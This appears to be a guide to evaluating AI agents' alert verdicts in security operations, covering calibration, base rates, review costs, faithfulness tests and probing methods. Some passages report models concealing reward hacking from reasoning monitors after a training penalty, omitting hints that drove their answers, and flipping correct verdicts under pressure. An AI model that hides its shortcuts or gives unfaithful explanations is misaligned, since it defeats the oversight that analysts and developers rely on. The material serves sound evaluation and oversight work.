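2. **Did the agent search them?** Confirm that it could reach those logs, that they cover the right machines and dates, and that the search returned all its results. Then run the same search for an event that certainly happened, such as the analyst's own login that morning. If that also finds nothing, the search is broken.
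3. **Would an attack have shown there?** Consider whether an intruder could have used a valid password, deleted the logs, or acted too slowly to stand out.

The empty search is evidence for "benign" only if the answers to the second and third questions are yes. Otherwise, the analyst should remove it from the reasons for the verdict and judge whether the remaining reasons are enough.

The check's first question would have caught the one attack that AIDA missed in its second scenario. The alert concerned a request for a single web address, part of a sweep in which the attacker tried many addresses in turn. The Strategist searched for that exact address and found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge reviewed the same incomplete evidence and agreed to close the alert. A sweep leaves many requests for different addresses from one source, so the Strategist should have searched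 for the source.

For each common type of alert, a SOC can list the logs an agent has to search before closing it, and have software reject closures that skip one. Analysts then don't have to answer the first question again for every alert, and can spend their time on the third, which requires more judgement.

When the necessary logs do not exist, the verdict should be "uncertain", and the decision to close or escalate depends on how common such attacks are and how much damage one would do. The analyst should also record the gap in the ticket, because a log missing from many cases is probably worth collecting.

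## Confidence and how often the model is right

The agent in the backup case was "95% confident" that the transfer was harmless. People use "confidence" for at least four different things, and a high value on one does not imply a high value on the others.

| Meaning | In the backup case | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | The agent writes "95%". | The figure is generated text, and may have little to do with the evidence. |
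| Internal probability | The model assigns "benign" a 95% probability of being the next word in its answer. | A likely word is not necessarily a correct one. |
| Agreement between runs | The agent answers "benign" in 19 of 20 repeated runs. | Every run may make the same mistake. |
| Strength of evidence | An analyst judges that the logs are complete and reliable. | Good evidence can still leave two explanations equally likely. |

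A model's internal state often indicates whether its answer is right better than the percentage it writes. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models it tested contained a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer was right, but that signal was almost unrelated to the one behind the written percentage. Adjusting the models internally so that the two matched made the percentages much more accurate. A SOC that rents a model over the internet usually can't make this adjustment.

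A model's confidence percentage can also just repeat a figure from its training data. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* describes small models that output 90% confidence on every answer because every training example had that figure. A safeguard that let the models close alerts only at 90% or above therefore never kept them from closing one.

Agreement between runs is just as easy to mistake for accuracy. In the same study, one of Google's smaller Gemini models gave identical verdicts when the researcher ran it twice on 169 alerts. Both runs wrongly closed the same 31 of the 59 alerts that showed an attack. Disagreement is more informative because when two runs give opposite verdicts, one must be wrong.

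### Likelihood and confidence in ICD 203

ODNI's directive on analytic standards, known as ICD 203, keeps the likelihood of an event apart from the analyst's confidence in the judgment. For likelihood, it gives analysts seven bands to choose from:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
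| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence depends on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and how well the analyst understands the topic. Agencies usually express it as high, moderate or low. In the backup case, an analyst could write, "The transfer was very likely a scheduled backup. We have low confidence in this judgment, because nobody has checked the schedule." A reader would then know to check the schedule, which they could not learn from "95% confident" alone.

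The distinction has been hard to apply. In a 2019 paper, the NIU complained that the same factors affect both measures, that agencies define the confidence levels differently, and that most products seem to default to "moderate". It suggested that the agencies consider replacing confidence levels. The agencies have kept the standards, and the Director of National Intelligence approved them again in June 2023, according to the official page *IC Analytic Standards*.

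The NIU paper also calls it nonsensical to say that a country will almost certainly invade its neighbour tomorrow while having low confidence in that judgment. This is fair for invasions, which are so rare that only strong evidence could make one almost certain. But the same pairing makes sense for alerts. If 98% of alerts are harmless, an analyst who has opened no records can correctly call the next one almost certainly harmless, but with low confidence because one log entry could change that judgment.

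### Calibration and the Brier score

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a SOC collects 200 verdicts that an agent stated with 95% confidence and finds that 170 were right. The agent's accuracy was 85%, ten percentage points below its stated confidence. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because an agent that was right 95% of the time would make about ten errors in 200 verdicts and almost never 30. If the SOC had checked only 20 verdicts and found 17 right, the evidence would be much weaker, because a well-calibrated agent would get 17 or fewer right about 8% of the time.

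The Brier score measures the accuracy of the probabilities themselves. For each verdict, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the verdict was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. The score is the average over all the verdicts:

- 170 right verdicts: 170 × (0.95 − 1)² = 0.425
- 30 wrong verdicts: 30 × (0.95 − 0)² = 27.075
- Brier score: (0.425 + 27.075) ÷ 200 = 0.1375

A perfect score is 0, and a system that always states 50% scores 0.25. Nearly all of this agent's score comes from its 30 confident mistakes. If it had always stated 85%, it would have scored 0.1275, only slightly better.

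A well-calibrated agent can still be unhelpful. If an agent states 85% confidence on all 200 verdicts and 170 are right, it is perfectly calibrated, but the analyst can't tell which 30 are wrong. Suppose another agent states 100% on 100 verdicts, all of them right, and 70% on the other 100, of which 70 are right. It is also perfectly calibrated and right 170 times, but its Brier score is better (0.105 versus 0.1275, where lower is better), and the analyst knows which half to check.

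Researchers often also report the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. This error would be 0.10 for the original agent and zero for both calibrated agents, so researchers can't use it to tell the helpful agent from the unhelpful one.

### How the base rate changes a verdict

Suppose 1,000 alerts include 20 attacks, and an AI system catches 90% of attacks and clears 95% of harmless alerts.

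| Verdict | Attacks | Harmless alerts | Share of verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Benign | 2 | 931 | 99.8% |

The vendor could truthfully advertise that 99.8% of the system's benign verdicts are right, even though the system misses one attack in ten. A benign verdict is still useful, because it lowers the chance of an attack from 2% to about 0.2%.

The same thing happened in the tests by Tsegai and colleagues. Their majority-vote method missed 54% of the attack alerts, yet their figures imply that 89% of the alerts it closed were harmless. For AIDA, the share was 99.3%.

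A confidence figure that is accurate in one organisation can be wrong in another where attacks are more or less common. If 200 of the 1,000 alerts were attacks, the same system would be right in 82% of its malicious verdicts and 97.4% of its benign ones. The same problem affects test results, because test sets often contain a far higher share of attacks than real queues. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, was nearly perfect at recognising false alarms in two sets of alerts. In the larger set, half of the 100 alerts were attacks. The two sets together had only 80 harmless alerts, so even with a perfect score on them, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3.7%. At that rate, the 980 harmless alerts in the original example would produce about 36 false alarms, twice the number of attacks caught.

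When attacks are rare, the Brier score also makes a program look better than it is. A program that gave each of the 1,000 alerts a 2% chance of being an attack would score about 0.02, which looks excellent, but it would not identify any attacks. A vendor's Brier score means little unless the buyer compares it with the score from giving every one of the same alerts the base rate as its probability.

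### Errors over several steps

An investigation usually takes several steps, and the chance of completing all of them is lower than the chance of completing any one. If each of ten steps succeeds 70% of the time, and a failure at any step ruins the result, the whole investigation succeeds about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰).

| Success rate per step | Success rate over ten steps |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
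| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Meyerovich, whose company sells AI software for investigations, uses the 70% example to advertise a talk at the security training organisation SANS, and calls it "the optimistic version". But it could be pessimistic, because the calculation assumes that failures are independent. If a few difficult cases cause most of the failures, more than 3% of investigations will succeed. An agent may also notice a failed search and try another. Meyerovich promises that the talk will explain how to raise AI investigators from barely passing to more than 96%.

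That figure also needs caution, because Meyerovich found that leading models sometimes correctly answered the test questions without opening the logs. An agent that remembers the answers to a public exercise, for example, will do worse on a new attack.

The same arithmetic applies to a single verdict that depends on several claims. In the backup case, a verdict of "benign" requires that only the backup software uses the account, that the outside address belongs to the provider, and that a job was due at 02:10. If the agent is 95% sure of each claim and the three are independent, it should be about 86% sure of all three.

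### How well calibrated are current models?

Language models are overconfident on most of the security tasks researchers have tested. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) gave three models 350 real reports about hacking groups and asked them to extract facts such as who was responsible and which software flaws they had used. The reports averaged about 3,000 words, whereas earlier studies had mostly used single sentences or paragraphs.

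The researchers measured confidence only for GPT-4o because it was the only one of the three models whose internal probabilities they could see. For each answer, they multiplied together the probabilities of the pieces of text it contained.

| Fact to extract | Calibration error | Brier score | Calibration error after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking group | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Campaign (group and start date) | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
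| Software flaws used | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

For campaigns, the model's confidence differed from its accuracy by 25 percentage points on average, and its Brier score was slightly worse than if it had always stated 50%. Training the model further on similar reports improved calibration for software flaws but worsened it for the other two. A company that trains a model on its own reports should therefore measure calibration again.

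Mezzi and colleagues also ran each model ten times on the same reports and concluded that the models were inconsistent. Their figures suggest that this was a minor problem. The uncertainty range for each model's average score was at most about two percentage points wide, while the models got about a quarter of the campaigns wrong. (Individual answers may have changed more than the averages.)

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these numbers are out of date, but newer work finds the same tendency. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) found that models were systematically overconfident about whether code was secure. Of the code they rated at least 80% likely to be secure, far less than 80% was. In the November 2026 simulation described in *Dynamic Reasoning*, two Gemini models' stated confidence about alerts had Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.18, where lower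 is better and always stating 50% would score 0.25.

The problem also exists outside security. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) tested 11 models and found them overconfident on average, most of all on hard questions, but underconfident on the easiest ones. If alerts follow the same pattern, the percentage is least trustworthy on difficult cases, where an analyst would most like to rely on it. A more accurate model may not solve this. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) compared 15 leading models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models had worse Brier scores than they would have got by guessing at random and stating the true odds of being right.

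#### The forecasting comparison

Forecasting contests are the best evidence that AI systems can produce good probabilities. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. They had won by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reached a similar conclusion on a different test, which compared AI models with people who had exceptional forecasting records.

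The professionals still had a slight edge individually and took the top four places in Wilson's ranking. Adding more bots did not help either. A team of all 274 lost to the professionals by about 12 points, so agreement among many weak systems was a worse guide than among a few good ones.

These results make it hard to argue that language models are inherently unable to judge their own uncertainty. But a forecasting contest scores a bot's probabilities, and every question eventually has an answer that the bot's developer can learn from. When a SOC agent wrongly closes an alert, the SOC may never find out. I expect an agent's calibration would improve if its developer regularly checked a sample of closed alerts and used the results to correct the agent's percentages. Good forecasts about world events are no evidence that the developer of a particular product already does this.

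### Acting automatically on a confidence threshold

Some organisations want the AI to act without waiting for a person whenever its confidence is high enough. *Dynamic Reasoning* simulated this in an invented company of 200 employees that faced 73 attacks over a day and a half. Containing an attack meant isolating the affected account or machine.

Under the first policy, a human reviewed every alert. Under the second, the system immediately isolated the account or machine if the model labeled the alert "malicious" with at least 80% confidence, closed the alert if the model labeled it "benign", and sent everything else to a human. A stricter version of the second policy required 95% confidence for isolation.

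| | Human reviews every alert | Automatic at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 |

Automatic containment was about three times as fast and needed far less human work, but it contained only about half as many attacks, partly because the model closed alerts about real attacks. A stricter threshold for "malicious" verdicts can't recover those attacks, because it doesn't affect alerts the model calls benign.

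The stricter threshold did not reduce false alarms much either. At 80%, the system isolated 16 accounts or machines a day, two of them wrongly. At 95%, it isolated 14 a day, 1.3 of them wrongly. About 9% of the actions taken at 95% confidence or above were mistakes, whereas a well-calibrated model would be wrong at most 5% of the time. That 9% comes from only about two mistakes in 21 actions, too few to prove that the model was overconfident. The clearer problem is that most of its "malicious" verdicts came with at least 95% confidence, so raising the threshold filtered out few of them.

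The comparison may also overstate how well human reviewers perform. The simulation drew their response times from a realistic distribution, but real reviewers also make mistakes, as the 46% miss rate in Microsoft's phishing trial showed.

Requiring high confidence before closing an alert helped somewhat more. In a related experiment, the smaller Gemini model could close an alert only if it was at least 90% confident and a separate risk score, calculated by ordinary software, was below 0.9. This rule kept open 14 of the 31 attack alerts that the model would otherwise have closed. The model still closed the other 17 with at least 90% confidence.

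The most successful design relied less on the model's confidence by sending the most severe and highest-risk alerts straight to analysts and letting the model decide only the rest. In three simulations, 102 of the 127 attacks that the system detected went straight to analysts. Gemini 4 decided the other 25 and hid none of them, while false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new simulations, most detected attacks again bypassed the model, but it hid four of the 23 it decided, so the first result was partly luck.

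### Choosing what to review

A confidence figure does not determine what to do, because a missed attack usually costs more than a false alarm. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, recommend escalating an alert when the chance of an attack is at least:

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold for escalating is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. A benign verdict at 95% confidence, if that confidence is accurate, leaves a 5% chance of an attack, so the analyst should close the alert. A calibration error of ten percentage points is enough to reverse that decision. If the agent's 95% verdicts are right only 85% of the time, as in the example with 200 verdicts, the chance of an attack is 15% and the analyst should escalate.

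Chowdhury and Tanvir found that their threshold greatly reduced the total cost of errors in a simulation. This is unsurprising because the alternatives escalated only at 50% or 70% and ignored the costs. The formula is sound, but the simulation used simple statistical models and no human analysts, so it does not show how people would respond to the recommendation.

The formula also doesn't consider whether a human review is likely to find the mistake. An analyst deciding which verdicts to check can use a fuller rule. Review a verdict if:

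chance of error × chance that review catches it × cost of the error > cost of review

In the example of 1,000 alerts, two of the 933 benign verdicts are wrong. Suppose that a review catches half of the errors, close to the 54% in Microsoft's trial, and that a missed attack costs $5,000 on average. Each review takes ten minutes of an analyst's time, which costs $10. If reviewers also escalate 14% of harmless alerts, as in the trial, and each wasted investigation costs $50, that adds an average of $7 per review, for a total of $17.

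| Verdicts | Chance of error | Chance of catching it | Cost of error | Expected saving | Review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 933 benign verdicts | 0.21% | 50% | $5,000 | $5 | No |
| Those about servers with customer data | 0.21% | 50% | $50,000 | $54 | Yes |
| Those based on incomplete logs, reviewed with the same logs | 4% | 2% | $5,000 | $4 | No |
| The same verdicts, reviewed with the missing logs | 4% | 50% | $5,000 | $100 | Yes, if the logs cost less than about $83 to get |

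The last two rows concern the same verdicts, which are about 20 times as likely to be wrong as the average verdict. But reviewing the same incomplete logs again is a waste of time because they don't contain the evidence of an attack. The analyst should get the missing logs or leave the alert alone.

The harm attributed to an error should include only the harm that closing that one alert would cause. An attack often sets off several alerts, so analysts may still catch it through another one. In the first three simulations with Gemini 4, the model closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. If the model misses a phishing email, there may be no other alert to catch it.

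The chance of error is the hardest number to estimate, and the agent's stated confidence is a poor substitute for it. A SOC can estimate it by checking a random sample of closed alerts, but the sample has to be large. With the costs above, reviewing every benign verdict would be worthwhile if more than about 0.7% of them were wrong. Because reviewers miss half of the errors, the SOC would have to check about 880 closed alerts and find no mistakes to be reasonably sure that the true rate was lower. At ten minutes each, the checks would take nearly 150 hours. A smaller SOC could spread them over several months, as long as the agent and the mix of alerts don't change much during that time.

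## Whether the model's stated reasoning can be trusted

An agent's stated reasoning is the explanation or step-by-step reasoning it shows for its verdict. An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to the reader, valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and faithful if it reports what actually produced the verdict.

An explanation can have any of these properties without the others. Suppose the agent in the backup case answered "benign" only because the account is named "backup-svc".

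| Explanation | Plausible | Valid | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup accounts often move a lot of data at night, so this transfer is a backup. | Yes | No | No |
| Every 40 GB transfer is a backup. This transfer is 40 GB, so it is a backup. | No | Yes | No |
| The account name contains "backup", so this transfer is a backup. | No | No | Yes |

The third explanation is the most useful of the three, even though an analyst would reject it, because it shows that the agent would also clear a thief who used this account.

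Faithfulness matters less when the analyst is settling one alert. If the agent cites a genuine schedule entry and a confirmation from the backup provider, the analyst can close the alert on that evidence, however the agent reached its verdict. Faithfulness matters much more when a SOC is deciding whether to rely on the agent for the next thousand alerts, because an unfaithful explanation will mislead the SOC about which ones the agent will get wrong.

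### Hints that models use but do not mention

Researchers often test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to one option, such as a note that an expert prefers B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models began to favour A on new questions too, but their explanations gave other reasons for the choice. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) found the same problem in models that write out long reasoning before they answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that, for some kinds of hint, such models disclosed the hint's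 influence as little as 25% of the time.

That paper distinguishes the "thinking" a model writes first from the answer it then gives the user, which people often confuse. A model could note a hint in its thinking and leave it out of the answer, so an analyst who sees only the answer would miss the hint's influence. The thinking can also mislead. The same paper cites 2026 research that examined models' internal activity and found that some models settled on an answer early, then kept writing reasoning that had no effect on it.

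A mention of the hint is also weak evidence of faithfulness. *Lie to Me* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful only if it depends on the hint to reach the answer, so mentioning the hint and then dismissing it does not qualify. By the same standard, an agent that lists the backup schedule among eight records has not shown that the schedule decided its verdict. The study's judges were three other AI models that received at most 4,000 characters of each reasoning text, so they could have missed a later mention of the hint.

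Hint experiments may understate how faithful a model's stated reasoning is on longer tasks. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but combining the results of six log searches that way would be harder. The 25% figure therefore may not apply to a SOC agent.

### Google's accidental experiment

Training can make a model's stated reasoning less faithful. In October 2026 Google described a small training run, separate from any production model, that had accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning. The penalty was meant to discourage reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. For example, a programming model might write code that passes the expected tests but fails on everything else.

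Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that the share of reward hacks left unmentioned in the model's reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% while hacking-related words in its reasoning fell by 61%, so anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was cheating less.

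If the 26% rise means 26% more hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is decent evidence that the penalty caused the change, although both were single runs.

A security vendor could create the same problem without meaning to. If it trains an agent on analysts' ratings of its explanations, the agent will learn to write explanations that analysts like, whether or not those explanations describe what produced the verdict. A buyer should ask whether the vendor has trained the agent this way.

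### What explanations do to people

Explanations can make people more willing to accept an answer without helping them judge it. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people classified reviews and answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Adding explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

Microsoft's phishing trial cannot show whether this happened there, because each wrong verdict came with a plausible justification and no group saw the verdicts without justifications.

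Explanations help when checking an answer is easier than finding it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had people look for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In difficult mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI also highlighted its route, because following a marked path is much quicker than finding one. The researchers argue that explanations failed in earlier studies partly because checking them took too much effort.

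Security verdicts also differ in how easily their explanations can be checked. If an agent calls a program malicious and names the line of code that sends passwords to an outside server, an analyst can check that in a minute. If it calls a transfer harmless because it found no suspicious logins, the analyst has to repeat the search. Explanations therefore probably help least with benign verdicts, where over-reliance does the most damage.

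### Five tests of stated reasoning

An analyst can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the case and checking whether the verdict changes. Suppose the backup schedule does list a job for 02:10, and the agent cites it as the decisive evidence.

| Test | In the backup case | If the verdict changes | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove the decisive evidence | Delete the 02:10 job from the schedule. | The verdict depended on that record. | Other evidence was enough, or the explanation is unfaithful. |
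| 2. Change it to its opposite | Make the schedule show that backups were suspended that night. | The agent takes the record into account. | The record had little influence, and the explanation is probably unfaithful. |
| 3. Reword the question | Ask "Is this a theft?" instead of "Is this a backup?" | The wording influenced the verdict. | This change of wording made no difference. |
| 4. Rerun from a fresh start | Investigate the original alert again in a new session. | The verdict is unstable. | The verdict is stable, but every run may make the same mistake. |
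| 5. Hide the earlier answer | Give a new session the records the agent collected, without its verdict or reasoning. | The earlier answer may have been holding the verdict in place. | The agent reads the records the same way without it. |

The second test is more decisive than the first. With the schedule entry removed, a good investigator might still conclude that the transfer was a backup, because the provider had confirmed receiving it. But the investigator should at least hesitate if the schedule showed that backups were suspended. When either of two records is enough to support the verdict, removing just one changes nothing even if the agent used both, so the analyst should also remove them together.

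The fourth test is a fresh run that repeats both the searches and the judgment, so a different verdict may only mean that the agent found different records. The fifth test keeps the records fixed and examines only the judgment. It can reveal an agent that guessed "backup" after its first search and interpreted everything it read afterwards based on that guess.

As with the swap test, one run of each version proves little. The fourth test shows how often the verdict changes when nothing else does. Here are some invented results with 20 runs of each version:

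| Version of the case | "Benign" verdicts out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Original | 19 |
| Schedule entry removed | 18 |
| Schedule shows backups suspended | 17 |
| Account renamed from "backup-svc" to "svc-14" | 5 |

If the schedule had no influence, a gap as large as the one between 19 and 17 would occur by chance about 60% of the time. The agent called the schedule decisive, but there is no good evidence that it mattered. The account name clearly did. The transfer may still be a backup, but the agent's explanation is no longer evidence of that, and the analyst should judge the schedule and the other records directly.

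The analyst has to make these changes in a copy of the records, since altering the originals would destroy evidence. The copy must also be consistent. If an email the agent can search mentions the 02:10 job, deleting the schedule entry will not remove the information.

AIDA cost 11 cents per alert. At that rate, the 80 runs would cost about $9, roughly as much as ten minutes of an analyst's time. That is too much for a routine alert but very little for a verdict about a server full of customer data. Software could also run the second test automatically on a sample of each week's verdicts.

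### Why "are you sure?" is a poor test

An analyst who doubts a verdict may ask the agent whether it is sure. The question adds no evidence about the case, but it can change the answer. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models changed 4–11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 15–34% when the user asserted something false. Researchers call this tendency to give way to the user sycophancy. Under false assertions, models switched from a right answer to a wrong one at rates of 13% to 27.5%. Even o3, a strong reasoning model from 2025, did so in 18% of trials.

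Asking an agent "Are you sure?" is a less reliable test when its error rate is low, even if it is more likely to abandon a wrong verdict than a right one. If 100 of its 1,000 verdicts are wrong, and the question makes it abandon 24% of the wrong ones and 8% of the right ones, it will abandon 24 wrong verdicts and 72 right ones. Three quarters of the verdicts it abandons will have been right. Of the verdicts it keeps, 91.6% will be right, compared with 90% before the question.

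Real models may not discriminate even that well. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges without any content made models abandon correct answers but did not make them correct wrong ones. Asking the question again did not correct the wrong answers either. For short factual answers, the persuasion came almost entirely from the alternative answer the user named rather than from the user's disagreement. An analyst who asks "Isn't this data theft?" and hears "Yes, you're right" has therefore learned very little about whether it is.

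*Room to Reconsider* (2026) reaches the more hopeful conclusion that a challenge with no new information can help a model correct itself if the model has room to reason before it answers. It also found that a short reply limit makes the model more likely to give in to the challenge. Both results may be right, because a model can reread a log it has misread but has little to reason about when it has misremembered a fact. Room to reason does not guarantee improvement, however. The self-reviewing methods in ALERT-BENCH had plenty of it and still overturned far more correct verdicts than wrong ones.

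A changed verdict can also be hard to interpret, because the agent may have found an error, given in to pressure, or been guessing all along. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) separates models that abandon a right answer under pressure from models that never had it, by checking their answers before any pressure against the correct ones. An analyst handling a live alert doesn't yet have the correct answer, so can't make this check.

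Users can sway a model's verdict before the model gives it. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that process images as well as text, with users applying pressure either in a single message or over several turns. In a single message, a plain statement swayed the models' answers 58% of the time on average, more than appeals to authority (45%) or social pressure (40%). An analyst who opens an investigation with "this looks like the usual backup" may therefore influence the result.

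*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) put models through eight rounds of pushback on multiple-choice questions. Among the models that were good at reasoning, the most common failure was giving a wrong final answer after written reasoning that stayed correct and reached the right option. So when an agent changes its verdict, the analyst should take a few seconds to check whether the new verdict matches the reasoning above it.

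The analyst can give the agent a new record, such as a login from an unfamiliar address, instead of expressing doubt. The agent may still respond badly, but the record at least gives it a reason to change its conclusion.

### The seven probes of VECTOR7

*VECTOR7* (Khan and Prithula, 2025) is a set of seven questions for testing a single AI claim when the correct answer isn't available. Each question tests a different aspect of the claim. The set was developed at Kent State University and draws partly on methods for interviewing witnesses.

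| Probe | Possible question in the backup case | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| V1. Procedure | Which searches did you run, and in what order? | Clear, workable steps |
| V2. Circumstances | Who created the backup job, and when? | The same details when asked again |
| V3. Falsification | What test would show that this is not a backup? Run it. | A relevant test with a meaningful result |
| V4. Rewording | Is it true that this transfer was not a backup? | A consistent conclusion |
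| V5. Change of context | Would the verdict hold for a personal storage account? | The same principle, suitably adapted |
| V6. External evidence | What is the record number of the schedule entry? | Specific evidence that someone can check |
| V7. Self-audit | What are you assuming, and how sure are you? | Stated assumptions and limits |

A reviewer marks each probe as pass, fail, inconclusive or skipped. Coverage is the share of probes that produced a pass or a fail, and strength is the share of those that were passes. Reviewers can also give some probes more weight. Khan and Prithula treat a claim as credible if coverage is at least 60% and strength is at least 75%. If a claim passes two probes and the other five are skipped, its strength is 100% but its coverage is only 29%, so the result is inconclusive. The coverage threshold is a sensible protection against an agent that answers the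 easy questions and avoids the others.

The procedure handles contradictions less sensibly. When two passing answers contradict each other, it changes both to inconclusive, which removes them from the strength calculation. If a claim passed all seven probes but two of the answers contradicted each other, it would then have five passes out of five, with 71% coverage, and would still count as credible. An analyst who caught an agent contradicting itself about who owned the outside address would want to know which answer was true before closing the alert.

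Khan and Prithula state that VECTOR7 measures whether a claim is defensible, and that a true claim could fail every probe. A false claim that passes is more dangerous in a SOC. Most of the probes prompt the model for more text, and a model that is consistently wrong can give consistent procedures, details and assumptions. They acknowledge that invented support can pass unless somebody checks it externally.

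#### Evidence for the method

In the main test on security claims in *VECTOR7 Technical Report*, Kumar, Prithula and Khan (2026) applied the probes to 20 statements about subjects such as encryption and network security. Nineteen of the verdicts matched the answers they expected. In the other case, VECTOR7 rated as credible a false claim that an encryption method called AES-CTR stays secure when it reuses a number meant to be used only once.

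But the records do not support the result. In 12 of the 20 cases, the recorded answer to the request for evidence is about a different subject from the claim. For a claim about blockchains, the answer cites the standard for QUIC, a network protocol. The researchers scored this as specific, verifiable evidence and rated the claim credible. For a claim about QUIC, the answer cites literature on Bitcoin, and the researchers blamed the AI for drifting off topic. Somebody most likely mixed up the records, since each answer would fit the other claim. Yet the final verdict matched the expected answer in 11 of those 12 cases. An answer about a different subject cannot properly test a claim, so the agreement must have come from another source.

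The scoring notes suggest that the scorers may have used the expected answers to decide which probes a claim should fail. Several scores carry the comment "Required false-claim failure", and another has "Required true-claim pass". If they did, the match between verdicts and expected answers is not evidence of how well the probes work.

Some of the expected answers are doubtful too. The researchers count "This encryption scheme is secure against quantum adversaries" as true, although it does not identify the scheme. Seven of the 20 claims had coverage below 60%, so they should have been inconclusive under the 2025 thresholds. The AES-CTR claim is one of them, so the stricter rule would at least have stopped it from passing.

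An earlier case study, *The Age of Epistemic Phishing* (Khan and Prithula, 2026), avoids the problem of expected answers. Khan and Prithula questioned Gemini 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 about their own design and use of data. They report that confident claims of openness often collapsed under questioning, while honest refusals to disclose held up better. However, outsiders do not know which claims were true, so the study cannot measure accuracy or show whether the claims that collapsed were false.

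A convincing test would use AI verdicts whose correct answers had been established independently, and scorers who did not know those answers. It would also compare analysts who used the full set of seven probes with analysts who spent the same time only opening the records. Without such a test, there is no good evidence that the full set improves decisions.

Individual questions can still be useful if the analyst checks the answers outside the conversation. In *The VECTOR7.COMPETE*, Khan, Prithula and Kumar (2025) imagine an agent that misses an intruder and reports that the system is clean, and an analyst who asks it to list every log it examined. The agent could list logs it never opened, so the analyst should compare the list with the software's recorded search history.

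In the rewording example, the analyst asks an AI to rewrite a firewall script for the opposite security requirement and treats reversed logic as a sign of weak reasoning. This is a poor example because a script for the opposite requirement should be different. Before running any of these probes, the analyst needs to work out whether a sound answer would change.

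## Assumptions and what would make the conclusion wrong

An assumption is a claim that a conclusion depends on but the evidence does not establish. In the backup case, the agent had records of the account, the time and the volume. The verdict of "benign" also depends on the assumption that only the backup software uses the account, which none of those records showed.

US intelligence analysts have to state any assumption their argument rests on. The Belfer Center notes that under ICD 203 they should also explain what follows if the assumption is wrong and identify signs that would change the judgment. An analyst can apply the same standards to an AI verdict.

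### Evidence that fits every explanation

Confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, affected West Midlands Police's assessment. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, list several forms of it. In the backup case, a biased analyst might:

- consider no explanation except a backup
- search only for records that a backup would leave
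- decide on the supporting records and disregard the conflicting ones
- stay just as confident after learning that a supporting record was false

Most alerts are harmless, so an analyst is not biased just for expecting one to be. But it is a mistake to count a record as evidence that an alert is harmless when an attack would have left the same record.

The likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of an empty search, also applies to any other evidence. Suppose the transfer used the account's correct password. The backup software and a thief who had stolen the password would both use it, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. Listing twenty facts of this kind would make an agent's report look thorough but leave a 5% chance of theft at 5%.

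### The key assumptions check

The CIA's *Tradecraft Primer* includes a technique for finding assumptions. Adapted to an AI verdict, it has five steps:

1. Write the verdict in one sentence.
2. List everything that must be true for it to hold, including what seems too obvious to mention.
3. For each item, look for a record that establishes it. Whatever has no such record is an assumption.
4. Ask what would happen to the verdict if each assumption were false.
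5. Check the assumptions that would reverse the verdict, and state any that nobody can check.

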